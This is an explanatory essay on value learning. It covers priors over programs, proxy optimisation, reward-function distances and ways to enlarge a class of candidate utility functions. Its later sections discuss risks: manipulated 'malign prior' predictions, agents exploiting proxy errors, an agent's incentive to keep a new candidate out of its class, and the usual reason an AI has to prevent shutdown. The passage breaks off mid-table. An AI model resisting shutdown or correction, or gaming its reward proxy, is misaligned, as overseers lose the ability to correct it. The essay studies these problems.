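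*Future directions for ambitious value learning* surveys other ways to supply the missing assumptions. Designers can specify a bias, such as hyperbolic discounting, and infer values given that bias. They can also have the agent learn the planner and the values together, starting by assuming people are roughly rational and adjusting the planner to fit. Both methods risk the errors about human choice described earlier, but the inferred values may still be good enough if the model of people's mistakes is only slightly wrong.

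Another possibility is to use evidence from inside the person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and be judging her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

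One version of the procedure in Alice's head estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. An observer who could read the procedure could tell which version she uses, but only by knowing which part represents "my chance of winning", and the variables in a brain aren't labelled. In practice, an observer would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, which also relies on assumptions about her.

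What people say is also evidence. An agent could assume that people's words and actions mostly reflect the same values, and follow some rule when they conflict. If the owner says she wants healthy seedlings and complains when they rot, the third and fifth rows become much less plausible. But words are behaviour too, and a strange enough planner could produce the same complaints from someone who wanted the seedlings dead. Her complaints count against those rows only because the agent assumes that people usually mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument requires only that designers make some assumption of this kind.

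People infer each other's goals well enough to live together, so they must be using assumptions of this kind. In the discussion of *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, one reader doubted that a business owner who seeks profit differs in any relevant way from one who tries to avoid it but always fails. The two would run their businesses identically, but helping them would require opposite actions. The reply was that people have a strong prior that others are pursuing what they want. Another reader suggested that people understand others by simulating them on a similar brain, and have more trouble when the other person's brain works very differently. An AI wouldn't automatically have either advantage, so its designers would have to provide a substitute.

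### A prior over all programs

A preference for simplicity can still help an agent generalise from labelled cases to unlabelled ones, even though it doesn't separate values from mistakes. If the heater had a thousand settings, "good from setting 500 upwards" would be a far shorter description than a typical list of a thousand verdicts. An agent that favours short descriptions would therefore learn from a few labels without a hard limit on its class of utility functions.

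In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff extended this idea to a prior that covers every program. In the version for utility functions, an n-bit program has weight 2⁻ⁿ, and the programs are written in a code that keeps the total weight at or below one. If some 1,000-bit program computes V, then V has a weight of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is tiny but above zero, so evidence can raise it. A function that no program computes gets no weight of its own, though programs that approximate it do.

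As with Sezener's criterion, no computer can do the exact calculation. Some programs never finish, and no general procedure can identify all of them, so an agent can't know which programs to include. It could set a limit on running time, but that would exclude any candidate that takes longer, and V might be one of them.

Christiano has also argued that using the exact prior to predict observations could be dangerous. Some of the programs in the prior simulate whole universes, starting from simple laws. A few of those universes may develop intelligent life, and some of their inhabitants may work out that agents elsewhere use this prior to make important decisions. They could then make some easily located part of their own universe output the data such an agent sees. Their predictions would be correct until the agent relied on them for something important, and would then change to suit the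 inhabitants' aims.

For this to work, the manipulated program must be about as short as the honest one. Christiano gives a reason it could be. An honest program needs the laws of a universe and directions to the place the data come from, and those directions may take many bits. The simulated inhabitants can concentrate on the places where predictions influence important decisions, so the manipulated program may effectively need fewer bits for this. In a value learner, the corresponding candidate would agree with V on every labelled case and serve someone else's goals in the unlabelled ones.

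This argument is speculative. The inhabitants would have to predict, from inside their own universe, who is using the prior and for what, and the agent would need enough computing power to run their whole history. A prior limited to fast programs would probably exclude them. Still, giving V a positive weight isn't enough if a rival that fits equally well has more weight.

### Averages that don't exist

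A value learner also has to average the scores its candidate utility functions give, and in a wide enough class the average may not exist. Philosophers face the same problem when they ask what a person should do without knowing which moral theory is true. A common proposal is to judge an option by its expected choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, averaged over moral theories weighted by their probability. Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, proves that this average is undefined on reasonable and extremely minimal definitions of a moral theory. He also argues that, under those definitions, any theory of how to decide under moral uncertainty must produce pathological results.

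Such an average can also fail in simpler ways than the one in Côté's proof. A theory that only ranks options supplies no numbers to multiply. Two theories may each supply numbers but have no common unit. Even with a common unit, the sum over an infinite class may not converge. Suppose the candidates have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and assign a certain act values of −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on. The products then alternate between −1 and 1, so the running total alternates between −1 and 0 forever.

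An earlier article, *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, avoids the first two of these failures by restricting the class. It considers mainly theories that specify how much better one option is than another, and only cases where those amounts are comparable across theories, because otherwise the expected value would be undefined. Utility functions meet the first requirement by definition, but designers still have to put them on a common scale. If that scale also runs from 0 to 1 for every candidate, the infinite sum always converges to a number between 0 and 1. However, this limits how much can be at stake under any candidate, and the stakes under V may exceed that limit.

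## How close the nearest candidate must be, and what extra candidates cost

A candidate close enough to V will also lead to good actions, so designers don't have to guess V exactly or put every function into the class. They need to know how close a candidate must be, and how many candidates the class needs to contain one that close wherever V lies.

### The loss from a near miss

Suppose candidate U differs from V by at most e on every outcome the agent could bring about. Let b be the best of these outcomes according to V, and c the one U rates highest. Then

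V(c) ≥ U(c) − e ≥ U(b) − e ≥ V(b) − 2e

The first and last steps hold because U and V never differ by more than e, and the middle step holds because U(c) is at least U(b). An agent that maximises U therefore loses at most 2e, as measured by V. The same bound holds for plans with uncertain results, because averaging can't widen the gap between U and V.

Losses can come very close to this limit. Suppose V assigns 8 to the greenhouse's mixed planting and 6.1 to a herb garden. A candidate with e = 1 could assign them 7 and 7.1, so an assistant that followed it would plant herbs and lose 1.9.

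An error does harm only if it differs between outcomes. If U overrates every plan by 100, e is 100 but the agent still picks the best plan. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about proxies, which are measures that stand in for the true goal. A proxy's errors matter only if they favour the behaviour that optimisation selects.

A value learner also gives some probability to other candidates, which adds to the possible loss. If every candidate ranges from 0 to 1 and U has probability p, the total loss is at most 2e + (1 − p)/p. With e = 0.02 and p = 0.95, that is about 0.09. With p = 0.5, the second term alone is 1, so the bound is uninformative.

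### Errors on outcomes nobody has seen

The bound requires U to match V on every outcome the agent could bring about, but designers can check only the outcomes they think of. Soares discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber to make an agent curious and creative by rewarding it for finding new regularities that it can learn quickly. Among familiar activities, science and art score well, but an agent could score higher by building devices that show it long encrypted sequences and then reveal the key. Soares calls such cases unforeseen maximums.

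A candidate can have a very small average error and still have a very large e. Suppose the true values of possible plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. U rates every plan correctly, except for a random one in 10,000 that it overrates by 20. Its average error is only 0.002, but e is 20. The table shows the average result for agents that compare different numbers of plans and pick the one U rates highest.

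| Plans compared | True value of the plan chosen | True value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 4.9 |

An agent that compares 100 plans rarely finds an overrated one, but with 100,000 plans it nearly always finds several and picks one of them. The results improve again at a million plans only because every overrated plan has the same error, so U still ranks those plans correctly against each other. *Optimizing the Score* cites research that found the same variety of patterns: optimising an imperfect proxy can help steadily, help and then harm, harm from the start, or harm and then help.

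*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) relates the effect of optimising a proxy to how common extreme errors are compared with extreme values of the true goal. As extreme errors become more common, the link between proxy and goal among the highest-scoring outcomes weakens towards zero, and further optimisation becomes useless. If extreme errors are more common still, the link turns negative and further optimisation does harm.

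The amount of data behind a learned reward also limits how hard an agent can usefully optimise it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model a system that learns from M comparisons between answers. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that training may create between the system's new behaviour and its original behaviour. If true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and each answer has a chance p of being relevant to a given prompt, the average gain in true reward is at most

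σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Once K exceeds the logarithm, raising it further can't raise this limit, and the system risks exploiting errors in the learned reward. To test the prediction, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on M of its comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The best true reward they could reach grew roughly with √(log M), and this relationship explained 95% to 99% of the variation. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases it by only about 40%.

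Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information about V a fixed proxy must contain to be safe for a very capable agent to maximise. The designers don't know which outcomes will turn out to be attainable, so the proxy has to put a good outcome first whichever ones are. The number of bits required is at least

D / α

where α is the highest average chance, across possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that grows as safe outcomes become rarer. If the safety threshold is 0.5 and maximising an arbitrary goal would typically yield about 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With α at one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits.

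This theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other, as in the class of all 1,024 ways to label the heater's settings. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would often still be enormous if outcomes fell into known groups of equal value. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. They also prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information about V can improve on the starting point if the designers limit how strongly the agent optimises it. They call this result Goldilocks' law.

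### Is value fragile?

In his essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that leaving out one part of human values could make the future nearly worthless. He imagines a mind that has almost all of them but lacks boredom, the desire not to keep repeating the same thing. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind seeks the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. Yudkowsky thinks more than one part of human values is this important, but not every part.

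How serious an omission is depends partly on how V combines its parts. Suppose V depends on five factors, each between 0 and 1, and a candidate leaves one out. An agent that perfects the other four still achieves at least 0.8 if V is the average of the five, but may achieve 0 if V is their product. The designers might not notice the problem in advance, because the candidate ranks familiar outcomes almost exactly as V does if the missing factor is close to 0.9 in all of them.

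Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it would be to reach a nearly ideal future, suggests that a future's value may be the product of several factors. If five factors vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, their product averages about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, and the top 0.1% score 0.48 or more. *No Easy Eutopia* calls a moral view "fussy" if few likely futures achieve at least half the value of the best feasible one, and "easygoing" if many do.

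Forethought argues that most plausible views are fussy. If value grows in proportion to resources, a mostly great future must put most available resources to nearly the best use. If value has an upper limit but good and bad things count separately, using one part in 10²² of the resources badly can lose half the achievable value. Views that subtract the bad from the good and then limit how much difference humanity can make may be easygoing, but Forethought finds them implausible. These estimates are for futures in which nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome, so they don't show how well an agent would do if it aimed for a nearly correct version of V.

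Some early readers of Yudkowsky's essay disagreed with him in the discussion *What is human morals and metamorals?* One accepted that relentlessly optimising an imprecise utility function would probably produce a dull universe, but thought this could happen only if a single agent gained an overwhelming advantage. In terms of the 2e bound, competitors limit the outcomes an agent can bring about, which leaves fewer outcomes on which a candidate could differ badly from V.

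Another reader compared human values to the 8,000-part utility function of the chess computer Deep Blue. Someone who lost all the parts could design a replacement knowing only that the aim was to win at chess. A third reader replied that the replacement wouldn't satisfy a Deep Blue that cared about the 8,000 parts themselves, as people care about their many values. The reply seems right, since V represents what people want, not the purpose for which those wants evolved.

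Both sides could accept the 2e bound. They disagree about how large e would be for a candidate that looks nearly right, and nobody has measured e for human values. Designers who don't know whether V is more like a sum or a product can include candidates of both kinds.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Subtracting one step-by-step reward function from another is a poor way to compare them, because doubling every reward changes the numbers but no decisions. Comparing the behaviour they produce can also mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite.

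Gleave and colleagues propose a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes any additions of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which don't affect the best behaviour, by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn at random. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions over a chosen range of situations. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect correlation and 1 for perfect opposition.

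A small EPIC distance limits the reward an agent loses by following the best behaviour for the wrong function. The loss is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖ · distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true rewards and K now measures how well the chosen situations cover those the agent would reach. If the best behaviour leads somewhere the comparison left out, no value of K is large enough and the guarantee fails. The guarantee can also be too weak to be useful. With γ = 0.95, K = 100 and a distance of 0.01, the limit is 320 times ‖R‖, but an agent that received ‖R‖ at every step would collect only 20 times ‖R‖ in total.

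Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of measures that take into account what actions lead to. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) also removes differences in how an action's reward is divided among its possible results, then puts both functions on the same scale before measuring the distance d. If the learned function prefers one way of behaving to another, switching to it costs at most

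k · (best total reward − worst total reward) · d

by the standard of the true function, where k is a constant for the environment. Skalse and colleagues also prove a limit in the other direction: some switch that the learned function approves costs at least a smaller constant times the same quantity. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. EPIC has neither property when losses are measured against the gap between best and worst behaviour.

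Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. Distance correlated with actual loss at 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC measure. Distance estimates were less accurate in a simulated robot-arm task, where two equivalent functions came out about 0.9 apart instead of 0, although the measure still ranked the functions in the expected order. A small STARC distance in one environment gives no guarantee about another environment where actions have different results.

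Both measures compare a candidate with the true reward function, so designers can use them in tests where they know that function, but not to check a candidate directly against V. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward functions learned by different methods and trusting large groups more. This helps only if the methods don't make the same mistake.

### Counting the candidates

Suppose V is a weighted sum of d features of the greenhouse, with every feature and weight between 0 and 1. If the designers allow ten settings for each weight (0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95), some setting is always within 0.05 of the correct weight. The class has 10ᵈ candidates, and one of them is within 0.05 × d of V on every outcome. The last column gives the bits of evidence needed to single out one candidate if all start equally likely. Each bit halves the number of candidates remaining.

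| Features | Candidates | Largest e for the nearest candidate | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.15 | 10 bits |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 0.5 | 33 bits |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 1 | 66 bits |

Keeping e at 0.15 with 20 features would take about 67 settings per weight, which gives roughly 3 × 10³⁶ candidates. Choosing among them would take about 121 bits of evidence. Adding features or finer settings therefore increases the number of candidates far faster than the evidence needed.

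Computation can be a more serious obstacle. An agent that checked a billion candidates per second would need about 3,000 years to go through 10²⁰ of them once. It could avoid listing them by keeping a probability distribution over the 20 weights, but that is harder when the candidates lack this regular structure.

### What a low prior costs

Suppose V has a prior probability of one in a million and a rival candidate has nearly all the rest. If each observation is twice as likely under V as under the rival, V becomes about as probable as the rival after 20 observations, since 2²⁰ is about 1.05 million. After seven more, V has over 99% of the probability. If V had been left out of the class, its probability would still be zero.

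Real observations are often less informative. Suppose V correctly predicts that the greenhouse owner will sit there on half of all evenings, while its rival, the enjoyment candidate U3, predicts 70%. Each evening then provides only about an eighth of a bit on average, so V needs about 160 evenings to catch up with U3. An assistant that acted on U3 in the meantime would have installed the seats long before then. The harm from a low prior is limited only if the agent avoids irreversible mistakes while it learns and some available evidence distinguishes V from its rivals.

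Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, argues for a similar trade-off in an AI's beliefs about the world. Designers could mix several priors instead of choosing one: versions of Solomonoff's prior based on different programming languages, a prior that favours fast programs, and one that allows for a universe no computer could simulate. The mixture makes it less likely that an important truth gets zero or negligible probability. Other true hypotheses may start with less probability than under a single well-chosen prior, but a superintelligence could gather and analyse enough evidence to make up for that. Bostrom therefore thinks it may matter more for the AI to be able to learn every important truth eventually than to learn many smaller ones quickly.

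If designers mix eight priors with equal weight, every hypothesis keeps at least an eighth of the probability that any one prior assigns it, so it needs at most three extra doublings to catch up. Even a small weight on a broader prior would have helped AIXI-atomic, which could consider only universes made of classical atoms.

The same arithmetic applies to a prior over candidate utility functions, and Bostrom extends his argument to goals by proposing a mixture of utilities. His assumption that evidence will be plentiful is less likely to hold for values than for physics. A superintelligence might run physics experiments very quickly, but much of its evidence about what people want would have to come from people, who take time to answer and may not yet know what they want.

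## Ways to build the class and to enlarge it later

A broad mixture of candidates protects people only if at least one candidate is close to V. Designers mainly use four methods to produce such a candidate. The table compares how each method would handle the owner's wish not to drain the village well, which was missing from the greenhouse assistant's class.

| Method | Candidates it allows | How it would express "do not drain the well" | What it tends to omit |
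|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of hand-chosen features | One for each setting of the weights | A negative weight on a feature that measures the well | Anything the designers didn't think to measure |
| Neural network trained on human comparisons | Almost any function of its inputs | Somewhere among its parameters, with no label | Anything that never differed between the options people compared |
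| Programs, with shorter ones favoured | Everything the programming language can express | A line that subtracts points when the water is too low | Exceptions that take many symbols to write |
| Sentences or code proposed by a language model | Whatever the model proposes | The sentence itself, or code for it | Unusual wishes, and concerns that nothing has brought up |

### Features, networks and programs

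Suppose one feature in a weighted sum is the water drawn from a 1,000-litre well, with a weight of −0.01 per litre. Emptying the well then lowers the score by 10 points, and the assistant will do it whenever that gains more than 10 points from other features. The last litre lowers the score by the same amount as the first, so the weight alone doesn't set a limit on how much water the assistant draws. To express a limit, the designers need another feature, such as one that equals 1 when the well is nearly dry and 0 otherwise.

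The agent still has to learn the weights. *Robots That Know What to Ask* treats wide variation in a feature across demonstrations as a sign that the feature has probably had too little guidance, because a feature that people consistently attend to stays nearly the same. If the owner's waterings left the well at very different levels, such a robot would ask her about the well's level, provided the well was on its list of features. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, learn a reward for language models in a similar space. They train a small classifier to tell expert answers from the model's own, using only a few features of each answer, and reward the model for answers that resemble the experts'.

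A neural network trained on comparisons needs no such list, but it will learn about the well only if people compared outcomes with fuller and emptier wells and noticed the difference. Designers also can't easily check what it has learned. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) partly addresses this by separating a reward model's internal activity into many features. A language model reads the texts that activate each feature and then describes the feature. One feature responded to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect, and another to structured content such as calculations and programming. Designers could search these descriptions for anything about shared water, though a description may be wrong.

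If the class consists of programs, the length of a rule depends on the programming language. Suppose a language offers 16 measurable quantities, two comparison signs, 32 thresholds and 16 penalty sizes. The rule about the well then takes 4 + 1 + 5 + 4 = 14 bits. Under a prior that halves with every bit, like Solomonoff's, adding the rule to a candidate divides its prior by 2¹⁴, or 16,384. Fourteen observations would make up for this if each were twice as likely when the owner cares about the well as when the owner doesn't. If a rule has ten exceptions, each adds a similar number of bits. If none of the 16 quantities reveals the water level, no program in the language can express the rule.

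### Candidates proposed by a language model

Searching through programs blindly is slow, so Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, have a language model write them. The model sees states from expert behaviour and from random behaviour, with no description of the task, and writes a set of reward functions in Python. Each function r gets a fitness score:

f(r) = average of log D over expert states + average of log(1 − D) over the other states

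D is the probability, computed from r, that a state came from the expert. The language model then rewrites the functions using states they misclassified, and the method keeps the functions that score best. It also trains an agent on the best function and adds the agent's behaviour to the non-expert examples. On four tasks in which a simulated body learns to move, agents trained on rewards written by GPT-4o earned 77% to 97% as much reward as agents trained on the true reward. Each task took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

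Fitness measures only how well a function distinguishes the expert from everything else. If nothing in the recordings affects the well, a function that protects it scores no higher than one that ignores it. Training an agent can expose the omission, since the agent may drain the well and so produce examples that count against the function that ignores it, but this is acceptable only in a simulation. *GRACE* also ends with a single function, whereas a value learner would keep several and weigh them against further evidence.

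Language models can propose values that people left off a list. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) started with criteria that people had written for each prompt, about ten apiece for general questions. During training, a language model compared eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current model and one from a comparison model, and wrote about eight new criteria based on differences that the existing ones didn't cover. Training on the human-written criteria alone gave a win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, and adding the new criteria raised it to 55.0%. Some of the new criteria rewarded evidence and practicality, and others discouraged excessive detail.

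However, the instructions required every new criterion to be based on one of the two answers, so a concern could enter the list only after an answer had respected or violated it. Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in each training step is at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding correct criteria lowers this limit, but nobody can calculate the limit without knowing which criteria are still missing.

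*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways people's choices can hide a value. If models already do something well, or if it guards against a rare danger, people seldom have to choose between an answer that does it and one that doesn't. Even when a choice reflects a value, it may be unclear which one. In one example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and an annotator prefers the longer of two polite requests for clarification. A model might infer a preference for detail, but the annotator explained that the shorter reply seemed dismissive.

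Bell and colleagues therefore had a language model draw principles from people's reasons for their choices and from general statements about how AI should behave. Tone, fairness and safety came up much more often in the general statements. Survey participants preferred the resulting principles to those inferred from choices alone, although models trained on the two sets performed about equally well on benchmarks. The greenhouse owner might likewise mention the well if asked what mattered to her, even if none of her past choices had involved it.

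Her sentence, "Do not drain the well," would still not be a utility function, because it doesn't specify how low the water may fall or whether the rule holds when the seedlings are dying. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much such gaps matter. They had language models propose principles that explained people's choices between answers, then applied each list of principles in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose an answer. In the other, the model judged the answers by each principle separately, and the majority decided.

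On average across three datasets and six model set-ups, the two methods agreed only 73.4% of the time. They matched people's actual choices 64.5% and 60.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When different models applied the same principle to the same pair of answers, they agreed on the better one 73.0% of the time, compared with 80.5% for repeated runs of a single model. Making the principles less vague raised agreement between the two methods to 78.4%. A written candidate is therefore incomplete until designers also specify what interprets it.

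*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that changes the list of candidate goals during a conversation. After each exchange, a language model proposes goals, including some the user never stated, and removes those that no longer seem likely. It then compares the remaining sets of goals in pairs and ranks them by their share of wins. In a separate test with 30 multiple-choice questions, this ranking method was right every time when the correct answer was among 20 candidates. When the model had to generate its own ten candidates, accuracy fell to 33.3%. The main difficulty therefore seems to have been proposing the right candidate.

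Their formal model gives the agent one point for each active goal it satisfies, so "leave water in the well" counts exactly as much as "grow one tomato". It could also reward an agent for getting the user to adopt many easy goals, which is the problem of steerable learning that Armstrong described.

### Values that follow from other values

People have never shown an attitude towards most of the things they care about. De Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He is confident that a stranger wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, though he has never seen the stranger near one, because he can infer it from other things the stranger presumably values, such as health. Similarly, someone who gets a flu vaccine values the vaccination because she values not having flu.

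De Font-Reaulx proposes that an AI represent these connections. The value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o) plus its expected effect on other outcomes x:

V(o) = r(o) + Σₓ [V(x) − V(not x)] · [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

Here P stands for the person's own beliefs about what leads to what. Suppose the owner has never mentioned the well, but the assistant knows she values the village having drinking water in August at 20, and not having it at 0. She thinks the village has a 0.3 chance of having water then if the well runs dry, and a 0.95 chance otherwise. If she attaches no intrinsic value to the well, its running dry is worth 20 × (0.3 − 0.95) = −13 to her. The assistant can therefore use a prior over a few basic values and a model of her beliefs to infer a concern that her behaviour has never revealed.

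De Font-Reaulx argues that ordinary utility functions lose this structure, because they record how much someone values a vaccination but not why. The criticism applies to candidates that reward single outcomes, but not to Dewey's, which score complete histories. If one of Dewey's candidates values drinking water, it already assigns a lower expected utility to draining the well. The structure is still useful for learning, because it lets an agent infer that someone dislikes flu from the value they place on a vaccination. But the agent can't use it to infer a basic value, which no other value explains. If the well's owner cares about it because her grandfather dug it, knowing that she values health won't reveal this. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an AI should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone smokes because they think it's harmless.

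### Adding a feature during use

When no candidate explains a correction, an agent can try to learn what is missing. Bobu and colleagues warn that repeatedly rebuilding the class from new data can fit it too closely to the latest observations. Later methods ask people for data about the missing feature itself. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes one called Feature Expansive Reward Learning. A person guides the robot through a few "feature traces", which start where the feature is strong and end where it is weak. To teach a robot not to pass over a laptop, the person starts the robot above the laptop and moves it away. A neural network then learns a function that falls steadily along each trace, with similar values at the start of every trace and similar values at the end. For the well, the owner could show the agent a series of states from nearly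 empty to full.

She could also just say that the well is getting low. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, in which a language model checks whether the robot's existing features account for a spoken correction. If they don't, the model names a new feature and writes code to calculate it. It may then broaden the feature, for example from laptops to all electronics, and remove features it classifies as irrelevant. The robot learns the weights from demonstrations.

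FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 in seven simulated navigation scenarios, where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst. In the scenario that required adding, broadening and removing features, it scored 0.99, while a method that could only add them scored 0.69. In a study with 12 people, participants rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method for understanding what they meant (p = 0.006). But the researchers had told them which preferences to express, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. According to the paper, the method fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences, which the language model can't infer from common sense. Removing features is also risky for a value learner, because if the model wrongly classifies the well as irrelevant, V drops out of the class until someone complains again.

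### Probabilities for a candidate nobody had thought of

Ordinary Bayesian updating can't raise a new candidate's probability above zero if it starts there, so enlarging the class requires another rule. London and Mohseni review several proposals. In the philosopher Richard Bradley's model, awareness grows by expansion, which adds a possibility, or by refinement, which divides an existing one. Both follow a rule called reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged.

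Suppose the assistant has seen the owner sitting in the greenhouse once by the time it first considers V. It could treat V as entirely new and give it a probability of 0.2. Or it could treat V as a version of the enjoyment candidate U3 that also takes the well into account, and split U3's probability equally between the two.

| | U1 | U2 | U3 | V | Plan B (mixed planting) | Plan C (flowers and seats) |
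|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | none | 6.2 | 8.2 |
| Expansion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.2 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Refinement | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 6.9 | 3.0 |

Both rows favour plan B, which is the right choice under V. With expansion, plan B wins only if V gets more than about 0.13. The ratios don't determine that number or which row applies, though the second row seems better here because the evening in the greenhouse supported V as much as it supported U3.

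Another principle, from Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, requires an agent's present probabilities to match the average of the probabilities it expects to hold after its awareness grows. An agent that expects to give V more weight later should therefore lower its confidence in the other candidates now.

### Why an agent would want a larger class

London and Mohseni's theorem about the value of costless thinking, introduced earlier, gives an agent a reason to examine its options more closely before acting. An agent's best act A has value U₀(A). On closer inspection it divides into two more specific acts, worth u₁ and u₂, and q is the probability of the first given A. The condition that the agent's valuation of A should not change on average becomes

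U₀(A) = E[q · u₁ + (1 − q) · u₂]

There must also be some chance that u₁ and u₂ differ, both specific acts must be possible, and the agent must be able to choose between them. The expected value of the best act after inspection is then strictly greater than U₀(A), because the larger of two numbers is never below their weighted average and is above it whenever they differ.

Suppose the mixed planting is worth 6, and the assistant has not yet considered whether to water it from the well or from a rain barrel. There is a one-half chance that both ways are worth 6, and a one-half chance that one is worth 9 and the other 3, with q = 1/2. If the assistant finds out which way is better and picks it, the expected value is 1/2 × 6 + 1/2 × 9 = 7.5. London and Mohseni show that if each round of thinking reduces value by a fixed amount and the gains shrink steadily towards zero, the agent should continue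 as long as the next gain is at least that amount.

They suggest representing acts nobody has thought of by a single "catch-all" act, so that discovering a new act counts as refining the catch-all. A value learner could similarly include a catch-all candidate for whatever is missing from its class. This candidate has no formula, so it can't rank plans, but it can make questions worth asking. Suppose the assistant gives a 0.2 chance to some unlisted concern that would either raise or lower the value of plan C by 10, with equal probability, and leave plan B unchanged. These effects cancel, so plan C still averages 8.2. But if the owner can name the concern first, the assistant can switch to plan B when the news is bad, and its expected utility is

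0.8 × 8.2 + 0.1 × 18.2 + 0.1 × 6.2 = 9.0

An open question is therefore worth 0.8 even though the assistant can't describe the possible answers. Without the catch-all, asking about unlisted concerns would be worth nothing.

The designers must decide how much probability to give the catch-all. Statisticians face a similar problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to an unseen species. Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated this chance as the share of observations that were the only one of their kind. If the owner has made 40 corrections, and six of the concerns behind them came up only once, the chance that her next correction reveals a new concern is about 6/40, or 0.15. This assumes that future corrections will resemble past ones, so the estimate will probably be too low for an assistant that moves from planting a greenhouse to managing the village's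 water.

The agent must also accept the candidates people add. Suppose its value criterion defines the correct candidate as whichever member of the present class best explains the owner's behaviour. The agent then values plan C at 8.2 and plan B at 6.2. If it can predict that adding V would make it choose plan B, the addition lowers its expected utility by 2, which gives it a reason to keep V out. Designers can remove this reason by defining the correct candidate in terms of something outside the class, such as what the owner would endorse after reflection. Each candidate is then a hypothesis about what she would endorse, and if she proposes a new one, that is evidence that the estimate of 8.2 was wrong. An agent that can already predict her proposal should lower its estimate before she makes it.

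## Diverse candidates and the willingness to be shut down

While designers are still adding candidates to the class, they need to be able to switch the agent off if it acts on one they would reject. An agent with one fixed utility function usually has a reason to prevent this, because it can seldom achieve much once it is off. Yudkowsky asked whether uncertainty over several candidates could remove that reason. People shut an AI down because they think it has the wrong goal, so an AI that could suspect this too might want to shut down.

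### Five options

In Yudkowsky's example, an AI gives weight to three utility functions, U1, U2 and U3. It has been acting mainly on U1 when it sees its programmers reach for the off switch. For this to persuade the AI to shut down, its class of utility functions must be diverse enough that no outcome it could bring about is nearly best for all three candidates. Its value criterion must also imply that people pursue something close to whichever candidate is correct. Finally, the class must include alternatives to U1, because an AI with only one candidate could only conclude that the programmers were making a mistake.

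If all this holds, the AI concludes that U1 is wrong and gives U2 and U3 each a probability of one half. The table shows the five options for the greenhouse assistant, using the original values of the three plans. The assistant has started planting tomatoes when the owner reaches for the switch.

| Option | What happens | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with U1 | Tomatoes only | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
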